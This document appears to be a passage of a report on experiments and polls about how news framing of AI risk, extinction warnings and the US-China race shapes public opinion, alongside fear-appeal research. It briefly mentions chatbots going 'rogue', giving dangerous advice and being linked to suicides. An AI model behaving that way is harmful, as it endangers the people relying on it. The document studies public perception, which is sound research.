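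Google searches for "algorithmic bias" and "AI ethics" also rose after the spring of 2023. A researcher in AI governance, who is closer to the people worried about extinction, estimated how searches about existential risk affected searches for other subjects, controlling for general interest in AI. Most of the effects were indistinguishable from zero. For each standard deviation increase in searches about existential risk, searches about copyright fell by 0.3 standard deviations and searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by the same amount. The researcher says the model probably leaves out other influences, so both estimates are weak evidence.

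All this is decent evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that talk of extinction left no room for anything else. But it can't show that present harms received as much attention as they would have without the warnings. ChatGPT had greatly increased attention to AI as a whole, so attention to bias could have grown even if the warnings slowed its growth. The extra attention to AI may also have come at the expense of unrelated subjects.

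There is even less evidence about editors. Allaham and colleagues' counts suggest that extinction took up little of the coverage of AI harms through October 2024, but they don't show what editors would have printed in place of stories about extinction.

Chatbot stories may even have drawn people towards the policy debate. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, report that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite the public letters and summits. Searches for "AI regulation" were near zero until late August 2025, when newspapers were reporting suicides linked to AI and the Raine family sued OpenAI. The timing does not prove that the stories caused the searches, but it fits poorly with the complaint that chatbot stories keep readers away from policy questions.

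### Longer articles

In an experiment published in Science Communication in 2025, with funding from Georgia State University, three researchers tested mock news articles, which gave readers more to read than five headlines. In May 2024 they surveyed a sample of Americans that matched the census on age, sex, education, region and race. All participants read a one-sentence definition of AI. One group then read a 426-word article headed "The Benefits of AI: Better Lives for Us All", and another read a 405-word article on the same subjects with a negative slant. For example, the positive article promised lessons tailored to each child, while the negative one warned that students might spend more time with devices than with teachers.

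On seven-point scales, the negative article lowered people's expectations of AI's effects on jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life by 0.80 points, while the positive article raised them by 0.40. The negative article increased the importance people gave to federal regulation by 0.21 points, but the positive one did not reduce it. The negative article also slightly lowered trust in science and made people more likely to agree that scientists should understand future problems before releasing more AI applications.

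Three features of this experiment make the effects hard to interpret:

- The researchers ended the survey for anyone in the two reading groups who spent less than 30 seconds on the article. The control group had no article to rush through, so nobody in it could fail this test. Hasty readers may be less interested in AI, and removing them from only two groups undoes some of the benefit of random assignment.
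- The published text gives identical figures, down to the p-values, for whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and for whether people support its development (+0.24 and −0.67). That may be a coincidence, but it looks like a copying error.
- Each article combined several arguments, so nobody can tell which one changed people's minds.

Shorter texts had smaller effects in a 2021 experiment by Wilson, Brewer and their colleagues. Some participants read one sentence about social progress, while others read one about a "Pandora's box" that mentioned the end of humanity. Support for developing AI was 59 percent after the hopeful sentence, 55 percent after the frightening one and 58 percent among people who read neither. Pictures of menacing film robots had no effect by themselves. The mock article may have had a larger effect because it was longer, because it gave concrete examples or because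 the experiment that used it excluded hasty readers.

Another experiment found that negative messages about AI's environmental impact also raised support for regulation. It made little difference whether a scientist or a journalist delivered them.

### Human-like wording

Critics such as Philip Ball worry that words like "rogue" put the blame on a machine instead of the company that runs it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a broader version of this concern in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* Between January and May 2026, they gave Americans on Prolific seven or eight pages of excerpts from real articles about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (such as those that choose videos). They edited each set of excerpts into two versions, one describing AI in human-like terms and the other in neutral terms. The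 human-like version about language models has "nobody fully understands how they think and make the decisions they do", where the neutral version has "nobody fully understands the mechanisms behind them".

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, and gave their views on loss of human control, AI replacing workers, safety testing and AI's overall effect on society. Hou and colleagues excluded anyone who got fewer than seven of nine comprehension questions right, which left 815 people, 718 of them in the four groups used to compare wording.

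The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of "no effect" means the data are five times as likely if the wording has no effect as under the alternative hypothesis. Unlike an ordinary significance test, this can distinguish evidence of no effect from a lack of evidence. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect and the other was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven favoured no effect, five were inconclusive, and one, on whether AI will match human teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect.

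This is fairly good evidence that neutral explainers can say AI "thinks" or "decides" without much immediate effect on opinion. It is less useful for judging headlines about a chatbot that went rogue, because Hou and colleagues deliberately chose explanatory texts and asked about responsibility using short, unrelated scenarios. Nobody seems to have tested whether readers respond differently to the same news event when the grammatical subject is the chatbot rather than the company, as in the Law360 and Bloomberg Government headlines about delusions. Effects may also depend on what researchers ask. In a German experiment with 862 people, machine-like wording in a news-style article increased trust in AI, but Hou and colleagues did not measure trust.

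#### The "Doomsday" packet

Hou and colleagues gave another 100 people excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, to check whether a single session could change opinions at all. Among the 97 who passed the reading test, opinions of AI's effect on society became less positive (Bayes factor about 147,000), and confidence that testing can make AI safe fell (Bayes factor about 37). Chance is a poor explanation for results with Bayes factors this large, but Bayes factors do not measure how far opinions moved.

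Readers apparently came away from the packet gloomier about AI, but the results favoured little or no change in how much responsibility they assigned to users and developers. The results were inconclusive on loss of human control, even though one excerpt warned that AI might soon "rival the immense power of nuclear weapons".

Hou and colleagues tested how participants changed from before reading to after, not how they differed from people who read neutral text. For several topics they also used different questions before and after, so some of the change could reflect the new questions. They call the evidence that participants used more human-like language in their own writing "strong", but its Bayes factor is only 2.7. "Weak" would be more accurate, and they use that word for a factor of 2.9 in the next paragraph.

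### AI experts and a Harvard audience

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, gave randomly assigned readings to AI experts. "P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of catastrophe. He emailed 1,090 people and received 111 responses, mainly from academic researchers. They rated nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly", before and after one of four readings:

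- an excerpt by the computer scientist Stuart Russell on why advanced AI may not do what people want
- Bill Joy's older essay on the dangers of new technologies
- a vivid near-future scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner
- a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction, as a baseline

Concern rose slightly, but not by enough to rule out chance. Field takes this as a sign that experts resist changing their worldviews, but the sample is too small to support that. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 per text. With groups of that size, an experiment can reliably detect a difference between two texts only if it is close to a full point on a five-point scale. The larger experiments found much smaller effects, so Field could easily have missed an effect of that size.

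*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a study without random assignment. Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard on 11 March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he co-wrote. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed surveys both before and after the event.

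The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or leave humanity permanently powerless, rose from 50 to 70 percent. People answered by choosing one of seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each, so the median answer moved up only one range, from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. The average rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent, and 61 percent of people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

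Estimates changed most among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject. Nine of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people who attend such an event are unusual and may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. The speaker was also one of the authors. The audience's starting estimate was 50 percent, far above the median of 5 percent in a 2023 survey of AI researchers. Respondents were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed "largely unimpeded", which probably raised their estimates. The survey suggests that an hour of argument can change the estimates of some newcomers who are already interested, but it had no control group, so the argument's share of the change is unknown.

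### What campaigners have tested

Campaigners also test messages to find out what will move people to act. Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that campaign or advise on policy, tested messages on 1,063 people. Risks to jobs and children had the greatest potential to mobilise people, and existential risk did worst in every demographic group. They suggest existential risk did worst because people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage poorly with dangers outside their own experience. They wrote almost a year before the warnings of September 2026.

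Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) complicates this result. In a dial test, people in a focus group turn a dial to show how they feel about each sentence they hear. In late July, the consultancy Engagious tried to make catastrophic risk plausible by citing warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August, it replaced these warnings with an account of the Hugging Face breach, which most participants had not heard of. Engagious reports "a sizable persuasive effect" and says many people were horrified.

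It gives no numbers. The August script also differed in other ways, since Engagious had replaced an argument that AI makes people dumber and acknowledged that the risks sound like science fiction. The result is therefore more a good idea for an experiment than a finding. If it holds up, a past event can make a future danger believable to people who distrust a chief executive's prediction. Coverage of the breach could then have mattered more than coverage of Evan Hubinger's estimate.

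### How large are the effects?

The scales differ, so the table gives each change as a percentage of the scale's range. A seven-point scale has a range of six points, so a change of 0.80 is about 13 percent.

| Who read or heard what | What changed | Change | Share of scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 1: five extinction headlines | AI's capability to cause existential risks | +0.28 (1–5) | 7% |
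| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3: five extinction headlines | the same | +0.25 (1–5) | 6% |
| Hoes and Gilardi, Study 3: five extinction headlines | the same | +0.31 (1–10) | 3% |
| Georgia State experiment: negative article | Expected effects of AI on daily life | −0.80 (1–7) | 13% |
| Georgia State experiment: negative article | Importance of federal regulation | +0.21 (1–7) | 4% |
| Kestin and Soares: an hour at Harvard, no control group | Average estimate of existential risk | +6.4 points (0–100) | 6% |

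Hoes and Gilardi got 6 percent on one scale and 3 percent on another for the same measure in the same study, so a twofold difference between rows means little. The gap in the Georgia State experiment is more informative because the same people read the same article, which lowered their expectations of AI (13 percent) far more than it raised their support for regulation (4 percent). Journalists who assume that a frightening article will produce political demands should expect it to affect readers' views on policy less than their mood.

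The better experiments all found that reading about AI's dangers can shift opinions on the dangers described, usually modestly. Hou and colleagues' results suggest that what an article reports matters more than whether it describes software in human terms. Hoes and Gilardi, who measured belief, and Trippenbach and colleagues, who measured potential to mobilise, both found that people respond more to present harms than to extinction. None of these results shows whether readers ended up with more accurate beliefs.

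### The missing experiment on competition

No published experiment appears to have shown readers an account that attributes AI risk to competition or the wider system, apart from messages about rivalry with China. Experts do raise these causes. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one expert answered that people think it stems from rogue AI and not from "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

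In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe development and faster, unsafe development. Their unsafe choices depended on how the race stood, not on how high the risk was or how they felt about risk in general. This supports the idea that competition itself can push people to take risks, as in the game between companies A and B. But the participants experienced the pressure themselves, so the experiment can't show whether readers understand it from a news report.

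The FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) offers tested advice on how to talk about AI, but it concentrates on bias and on how people can design AI for the public good. It advises communicators to move away from stories centred on corporate interests and inevitable harms. A report on rushed safety tests could easily centre on both, so it would be useful to know whether the advice applies there.

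The invented story about the heart patient's chatbot would make a simple test. Researchers could write three versions:

1. The chatbot gave a patient dangerous advice, and the article does not mention the tests.
2. The article has the same headline, but its last paragraph adds that the maker shortened its tests because of a rival.
3. The article contains the same facts as version 2, with the shortened tests in the headline and the first paragraph.

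Comparing versions 1 and 2 would show the effect of new information, while comparing versions 2 and 3 would show the effect of emphasis alone. The second comparison would address Scheufele and Tewksbury's complaint about studies that don't separate presentation from content. It would also test Entman's claim that a scattered fact does not challenge the dominant frame. If 20 percent of readers named competition as the main cause after version 2 and 30 percent did so after version 3, researchers would need only about 300 people per version to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

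Researchers should also ask readers who is to blame and what should be done. Readers might want a minimum testing period for every company, a better filter for the company in the news story, or faster work by the company they want to win. A second questionnaire a month later would show whether those answers lasted.

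## Experiments and polls: does the race with China persuade the public?

Rivalry with China is the only form of AI competition that researchers have tested as a message on readers. The argument that America must win does not seem to have turned most of the public against safety rules. Many Americans rate leadership in AI as important, but when pollsters make them choose between leadership and safety rules, more of them usually choose the rules. The main exception is a September 2026 poll, in which respondents split over whether to slow down and risk falling behind.

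### Three messages about an arms race

Zhang and Dafoe (2019), in *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, describe an experiment on 2,000 Americans whom the polling company YouGov surveyed in 2018. (Dafoe also co-wrote the paper on structural risk.) All participants first read that, according to leading analysts, the United States and China were beginning an AI arms race. A control group read nothing more. Each of the other three groups read one additional message:

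- The nationalist message argued for much more investment to stay ahead of China. It quoted a leaked memo by a security official who compared China's programme to the Manhattan Project.
- The Musk message warned that, to stay ahead, both countries might rush out military AI they could not fully understand or control, with catastrophic accidents as a possible result. It ended with Elon Musk naming competition over AI as the most likely cause of a third world war.
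- The Hawking message repeated that warning word for word but ended with the physicist Stephen Hawking, who called AI potentially the worst event in the history of civilisation and added that researchers could also create it for the good of the world.

Everyone then judged two statements. One was that the US should invest more in military AI to avoid falling behind China, "even if doing so may exacerbate the arms race". The other was that the US should work hard to cooperate with China, even if that meant giving up some American advantages.

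Zhang and Dafoe report that the Musk message reduced agreement with the investment statement by 27 percent. The full results in *Appendix B* show a change much smaller than 27 percentage points. The average scores below are on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), with "I don't know" counted as the average answer, as in *Appendix A*.

| Message | Agree: invest more | Disagree: invest more | Average score: invest more | Agree: cooperate |
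|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.4% | 13.8% | 0.61 | 48.5% |
| Nationalist | 47.8% | 17.0% | 0.54 | 45.9% |
| Musk | 46.1% | 19.8% | 0.45 | 50.3% |
| Hawking | 49.7% | 12.9% | 0.60 | 51.2% |

The share who agreed fell by about 3 percentage points, and the share who disagreed rose by 6. The 27 percent figure matches the fall in the average score from 0.61 to 0.45, but a percentage change is misleading on a scale with zero in the middle. If Zhang and Dafoe had numbered the same answers from 1 to 5, the average would have fallen from 3.61 to 3.45, or less than 5 percent. The change is 4 percent of the scale's range, about the same as the Georgia State article's effect on support for regulation. The survey's *Executive summary* describes the effect better when it says the message "slightly decreases" support.

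Even this small effect may be partly due to chance. Three messages and two statements made six comparisons. If no message had any effect, the chance that at least one comparison would pass the usual 5 percent significance test would still be roughly one in four.

The Hawking message makes the result harder to interpret. It contains the same warning as the Musk message, about the pressure on competing states to deploy AI, yet support for military investment barely changed. Explaining how racing causes danger did not reliably change minds by itself. Musk's line about a world war may have made the difference, or Hawking's hopeful ending may have cancelled out the warning.

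The nationalist message, the closest to what lobbyists say in Washington, did not increase support for military AI either. But the control group had also just read that an arms race was beginning. The experiment therefore tested how an argument for winning the race affects people who have already read about it. To test the competition frame itself, Zhang and Dafoe would have needed a group that read nothing about a race.

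People who wanted more military AI were about as likely as anyone else to want cooperation with China (the correlation between answers to the two statements was −0.05). Zhang and Dafoe think communicators need to explain that the two goals conflict, and they say the Musk message made people more likely to see the conflict. The evidence for this in *Appendix C* is weak, since the correlation was −0.12 in the group that got the message and −0.06 in the control group. Their broader point still helps explain later polls, because people will endorse both goals until they are asked to give one up.

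### How important is it to lead?

RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) concludes that the public's answer to whether AI is a "must-win" contest is "a resounding yes". RAND surveyed 2,000 Americans in spring 2025 and paid for the work from its own income and philanthropic gifts. On a scale from 0 to 10, 37 percent rated the importance of US leadership a 10, and 72 percent rated it at least a 6. The figures for concern about China becoming the leader were nearly identical.

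Those ratings are high, but RAND's questions don't fully support its conclusion. Neither question mentioned a drawback or another goal, so someone who rated leadership a 10 might also rate safety testing a 10.

The choice of scale also matters. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 43 percent of 3,488 adults surveyed in June 2026 called US leadership extremely or very important, and another 34 percent called it somewhat important. The total of 77 percent is close to RAND's 72, while the 43 percent alone is far lower. A newspaper could use the same answers to report that either "most Americans" or "fewer than half" consider US leadership important.

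Pew also found that leadership was extremely or very important to 54 percent of Republicans and 34 percent of Democrats, and to 56 percent of people aged 65 or over and 26 percent of those under 30.

A better measure is to have the same people rate leadership alongside other goals. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC did this on 24–28 September 2026, after two weeks of heavy coverage of extinction warnings and President Trump's reply to them. About eight in ten of the 2,140 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said this about competing with China, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that Republicans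 and Democrats largely agreed about human control but differed on competition with other countries.

Jones (2026), in *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds*, describes a similar ordering in a poll that Semafor published in March. AI guardrails and copyright protection both had more support than the view that America must lead China in technology. The poll's sponsor, the Human Artistry Campaign, has an obvious stake in the result because it campaigns for copyright protection and represents actors, musicians and writers whose work AI threatens. Jones gives neither the question wording nor the sample size, so the poll adds little to AP-NORC's.

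### Making people choose

Pollsters have also asked directly whether caution is worth a loss of speed or position. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports two surveys by Swartz's firm, Change Research, of 2,299 registered voters in March 2025 and 2,702 in April 2026. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) summarises a poll that Politico published on 16 September 2026. The Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) on 30 September.

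The approach is not new. In June 2024, as TIME reported, the AI Policy Institute put such a choice to 1,040 Americans.

| Poll | The cautious option | What it might cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIME: AI Policy Institute, June 2024 | "a careful controlled approach" | Being the first country to get extremely powerful AI | 75% of Democrats and 75% of Republicans chose caution |
| Swartz: Change Research, March 2025 | Stricter rules | American companies less competitive globally | Majority for rules |
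| Swartz: Change Research, April 2026 | Stricter rules | Potentially the lead, to China | Majority for rules |
| Goddard: Politico, September 2026 | Slowing down to reduce the risk that AI destroys humanity | Potentially falling behind | Split |
| Quinnipiac University Poll: September 2026 | Independent safety standards for companies | Slower AI development | 86% support, 9% oppose |

The wording explains some of these results. Few people will reject a "careful controlled approach" when the alternative is moving "as fast as possible". The cautious option in that poll also included keeping dangerous tools away from terrorists and foreign adversaries, so people worried about China had a reason to choose it. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for more cautious AI development, and its poll is mainly useful as a sign that this pattern predates 2026.

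Comparing the Quinnipiac and Politico polls is more informative because they came out only two weeks apart. Quinnipiac's question on standards included the phrase "even if it slows down AI development", which puts the burden on companies and doesn't mention other countries. Politico's question was about the country falling behind. In that poll, 63 percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, but respondents were divided over whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially lose ground to reduce that risk. Trump voters were especially likely to want to keep the lead.

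This is the best evidence that the race argument persuades the public. Slowing down is itself popular, since 77 percent of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted American companies to slow down or to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The thought of a rival getting ahead may have turned a large majority into an even split. But independent standards are also a milder request than a national slowdown, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the thought of a rival.

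Change Research's poll named China and still found a majority for stricter rules. Swartz does not give the percentages, so it is unclear how much his result differs from Politico's. The difference would be small if the majority was 52 percent but large if it was 65. He reports that more Republicans favoured regulation than opposed it, even when the question mentioned losing the lead.

Questions about giving up a lead also presuppose that respondents think there is one. In Pew's June survey, only 12 percent said the United States was ahead of China in developing AI, while 36 percent said China was ahead and the rest called it even or weren't sure. A voter who thinks China is winning may feel that stricter rules would do no further harm, or that they are too risky now. Pollsters could find out by asking the same people both questions.

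None of the five choices includes an agreement under which China would accept the same rules. A question about slowing down unilaterally describes the least attractive form of caution, like being the only company that tests in the game between companies A and B. Zhang and Dafoe's statement about cooperation, which mentioned common safety standards, came closer to describing such an agreement. Among respondents who saw no added message, about half agreed with the statement and 16 percent disagreed.

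### Wanting the lead and the rules

The same people can rate leadership highly and support regulation. In March 2025, Change Research found majorities for stricter rules and for keeping America's lead in AI. If 60 percent held each view, at least 20 percent held both. Someone who rates leadership 8 out of 10 and safety 9 might tell RAND that leadership matters a great deal, but choose stricter rules when Change Research asks.

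Politicians and lobbyists can therefore truthfully say that Americans want to lead in AI, but RAND's ratings don't show that Americans want to lead at the expense of safety rules. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah science teacher whom the Associated Press interviewed about its poll, objected to the reasoning she summed up as "they're doing it, so we have to do it".

### Did the news have anything to do with it?

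None of these pollsters appears to have measured how much news about an AI race their respondents had seen, so the polls cannot show how the competition frame affected opinion. Suppose 65 percent of voters would favour stricter rules if they had never heard of a race with China, and 55 percent do now. The race argument would have persuaded a tenth of voters, but a pollster would still report a majority for stricter rules.

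A few of the results do offer indirect evidence. RAND found that people who were more familiar with AI applications rated American leadership as more important, after controlling for age, sex and education, but were no more or less worried about Chinese leadership. RAND takes this to mean that the worry reflects broader attitudes to China. If stories about the AI race had caused the worry, one might expect people who know more about AI to worry more. But familiarity with applications like ChatGPT is a poor measure of news consumption, because people who have never used a chatbot can still hear about the race on television.

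Change Research's two surveys found majorities for stricter rules both before and after the White House published its plan for winning the AI race. The questions were worded differently, so the results rule out a collapse in support but not a modest decline.

Distrust of the people who make the race argument may be part of the reason it hasn't persuaded more of the public. In the AP-NORC poll, 67 percent disapproved of how Trump was handling AI, and in Quinnipiac's, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The argument could still work well on people who trust Trump. That would fit the partisan gaps in the Pew, AP-NORC and Politico polls, but so would the simpler explanation that Republicans already cared more about competing with China.

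Pollsters have also left out competition between companies. Quinnipiac asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to do harm (52 percent) or autonomous AI agents doing harm (33 percent), which roughly correspond to misuse and accidents. Respondents could not choose companies cutting tests to beat each other, so the results don't show how well the public understands competitive pressure.

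A pollster could cheaply measure the effect of mentioning China by splitting a sample at random. One half would be asked whether they support a minimum testing period "even if it slows down AI development", and the other half whether they support the same rule "even if China takes the lead". With 1,000 people in each half, the poll would probably detect a difference of about six points. To learn whether news coverage has the same effect, the pollster would also have to find out what respondents had been reading and watching, and question them again after the coverage changed.

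## Research on other dangers: conveying catastrophe

Researchers have tested only a few messages about AI, but they have spent decades testing warnings about cancer, car crashes, infectious disease and climate change. That work suggests that frightening messages usually persuade people a little, and more so if they also describe an effective response. There is less evidence that such messages lead to action that takes time or effort. These findings apply only partly to news about human extinction, because no danger is more severe and readers can do very little about it alone.

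### Controlling the danger or controlling the fear

Psychologists call a message a fear appeal if it describes a serious and likely threat in order to persuade people to follow a recommendation. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in *Putting the fear back into fear appeals* (1992) to explain why such messages work in some studies and fail in others. Witte (1995), in *Generating Effective Risk Messages*, describes how a person reacts:

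1. The person judges the threat: how bad the harm would be (severity) and how likely it is to happen to them (susceptibility). If the threat seems trivial or irrelevant, they lose interest and the message has no effect.
2. If the threat seems serious, the person judges efficacy: whether the recommended response would work and whether they could carry it out. If the message doesn't cover this, they rely on what they already believe.
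3. If efficacy seems to outweigh the threat, the person acts against the danger. If the threat seems to outweigh efficacy, they defend themselves against the fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the danger or deciding that somebody is manipulating them.

Witte uses skin cancer as an example. Someone who trusts sunscreen will wear it at the beach, while someone who thinks it is too late for sunscreen will try not to think about cancer. Perceived threat determines how strongly people react, and perceived efficacy, their belief that they can protect themselves, determines whether they try to reduce the danger or only their fear. A more frightening message can therefore help if the audience believes it can act on the danger, but do harm if the audience doubts it.

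Radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses and can cause lung cancer, illustrates the first step. In 1988 US officials said 80 million households should test for it. The tests were cheap and the problem was fairly easy to fix, but most people did nothing, because they thought that radon was a minor danger and that their own homes had less of it than average.

Witte illustrates the second step with the aftermath of the Chernobyl nuclear accident. European authorities tried to reassure people that their own reactors were safe. In a poll near two French nuclear power stations, only 11 percent wanted information about the risk of an accident. Forty percent wanted to know how the authorities would protect the public if one happened, and 43 percent wanted to know about preventing accidents and about the effects of radiation. Most respondents wanted information about efficacy, which the reassurances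 did not address.

The model is hard to disprove because threat and efficacy have no common unit, so a researcher can explain almost any failure afterwards by saying that people felt too little threat or too little efficacy. A fair test has to vary both and predict the result in advance.

### What decades of frightening messages have done

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. Each study compared the attitudes, intentions or behaviour of a group that received a frightening message with those of a comparison group. The average effect was d = 0.29, with a 95 percent range of 0.22 to 0.35.

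The statistic d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals differ from one another. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.29 means the average person who saw the frightening message scored above about 61 percent of the comparison group, compared with 50 percent if the message had no effect.

In Tannenbaum and colleagues' meta-analysis, fear appeals had an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations when they included a statement about efficacy, telling people that they could act against the threat and that doing so would work. Without such a statement, the effect was 0.21. This means that about 67 percent of people who received a message with an efficacy statement would be more persuaded than the average person in the comparison group, compared with 58 percent for messages without one. Efficacy statements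 therefore seem to help, as Witte's model predicts. But the model also implies that a frightening message without a workable response should backfire, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

One explanation is that people can already know how to respond to a danger even when a message omits efficacy information. Most of the samples were about health, and smokers, for example, already know that they could stop smoking. Viewers of a television report about runaway AI have no such knowledge, so the reassuring result may not apply to them.

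In *Threatening communication* (2013), Peters, Ruiter and Kok applied a stricter test, accepting only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In the six studies that qualified, the effect of threat depended on efficacy. That is a small number of studies, but experiments of this design suit the question better than a comparison between studies that differ in many other ways.

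Making a message more frightening doesn't seem to make it much more persuasive. In the 21 samples that allowed the comparison, Tannenbaum and colleagues found a difference of −0.05 between highly and moderately frightening messages, with a range from −0.34 to 0.24, which leaves room for a modest effect in either direction. Still, a producer who opens a programme with "Doomsday warning!" has little reason to think the phrase will persuade viewers better than a calmer one.

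This research measures what people think or intend far more often than what they do. *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns* (2024) reviewed 54 articles and found only one that measured behaviour. In that study, a frightening flipchart about tetanus led to no more vaccinations than a flipchart without the fear appeal.

Practitioners still disagree about fear appeals. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective. Dolores Albarracín, one of Tannenbaum's co-authors, advised against using fear alone. In Medical Xpress' *Fear-based appeals effective at changing attitudes, behaviors after all* (2015), she said that teaching people the skills they need would probably work better in most cases.

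### Frightening people about the climate

Climate change resembles AI risk more closely than skin cancer does, because no individual can prevent it. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. They randomly assigned each person to one intervention or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention presented scientific facts in a "doom and gloom" style to arouse negative emotion. Among the others, one asked people to write a letter to a child who would read it as an adult, and another described successful campaigns.

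| What they measured | Most effective intervention | Change from control |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | Making it feel close in place and time | +2.3% |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | Writing to a future adult | +2.6% |
| Willingness to share a climate tip on social media | Arousing negative emotion | +12.1% |
| Trees planted by doing a tedious task (0–8) | None | No increase |

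For the last measure, participants could have real trees planted by searching pages of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit. Each finished page funded one tree, and participants could stop at any time. The frightening message increased willingness to share the tip more than any other intervention, but people who saw it appeared to plant fewer trees than the control group.

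Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that feeling helpless may explain the fall in tree planting, since planting one tree can seem pointless after reading about a planetary disaster. That would fit Witte's model. Another possible explanation is that participants ran out of patience, because the interventions that reduced planting took the longest to complete. When the researchers adjusted for time spent, five interventions increased planting, but the frightening message did not.

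The study shows that fear can increase an easy action without increasing one that takes more effort, but it is weaker evidence that fear discourages effort. Half the participants finished all eight pages anyway, so any message had less room to increase effort.

The effect of fear also varied with people's belief in climate change. Among those with low to moderate belief, the frightening message appeared to reduce support for climate policies, although it made even sceptics more willing to share the tip. A campaigner who judged the message by how widely people shared it could miss that it was losing undecided voters.

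Of the 11 interventions, the one about successful campaigns is the closest to a message about efficacy. Its examples included the restoration of the ozone layer and local protests that led the governors of five American states to plan a charging network for electric cars. It increased belief in climate change even among people who started with little, and it increased support for policies among those with moderate to high belief, but it did not increase tree planting.

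### Why scale is hard to feel

An article about extinction also has to convey a number of deaths that nobody can picture. In an experiment published in 2007 by Deborah Small, George Loewenstein and Paul Slovic, people who had just earned a few dollars for completing a survey could give some of it to a children's charity. One group read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and gave about twice as much as a second group, which read statistics about millions of people in Africa who were short of food. A third group read both and gave much less than the first.

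Slovic's explanation is that feelings don't grow in proportion to the number of victims. The experiment does not test this directly, because it compares a named child with a statistic rather than a thousand victims with a million. It does show that a very large number can fail to move people, and can even weaken the effect of a story that would otherwise move them. Adam Raine's parents could describe their son to a reporter, but nobody can describe the individual victims of a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

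Extinction is also hard to convey because it differs from other disasters partly in the loss of everyone who would have lived later. The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare three outcomes: peace, a war that kills nearly everybody, and a war that kills everybody. He thought the difference between the second and third was much greater than that between the first and second, because survivors could rebuild and have descendants.

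In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Schubert, Caviola and Faber put a version of this comparison to 2,507 people in Britain and the United States, with a catastrophe that kills 80 percent of humanity as the middle outcome. Participants thought extinction needed to be prevented, but they did not generally think it uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that left survivors.

This isn't simply a failure to grasp large numbers. In a world of 8 billion people, a catastrophe that killed 80% would kill 6.4 billion, and extinction would kill another 1.6 billion, so anyone who counts only the deaths of people now alive should consider the first loss worse. Schubert and colleagues found that more people judged extinction uniquely bad when asked about an animal species, when humanity died out with less direct suffering, or when prompted to consider the long-term consequences.

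Most readers of a headline about extinction probably think of a terrible number of deaths rather than the end of human history. Researchers distinguish carefully between extinction risk and other catastrophic risk, but reporters would have to explain that distinction for it to matter to readers. Readers who still consider the two outcomes similarly bad after that explanation have not necessarily misunderstood it, since philosophers disagree about how much people who don't yet exist should count.

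### Applying this to AI

A warning of extinction is extremely high in severity but weak on susceptibility, since many people may not believe it will happen to them, and on efficacy, since no precaution at home would protect them. In the lines that Fox News quoted from NBC and ABC in September 2026, viewers learned that AI companies' leaders wanted to slow down, which is a response to the danger for chief executives to carry out, not viewers.

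Witte's model was designed mainly for hazards that people can avert themselves, and it fits political action poorly. She lists angry protests by people who live near a nuclear reactor as a way of controlling fear, along with denial and avoidance. But if the protest closes the reactor, the protesters have controlled the danger. To apply the model to AI, researchers would need to treat protests, votes and letters to legislators as possible ways of controlling the danger. They would also need to ask whether people expect others to join in and governments to listen.

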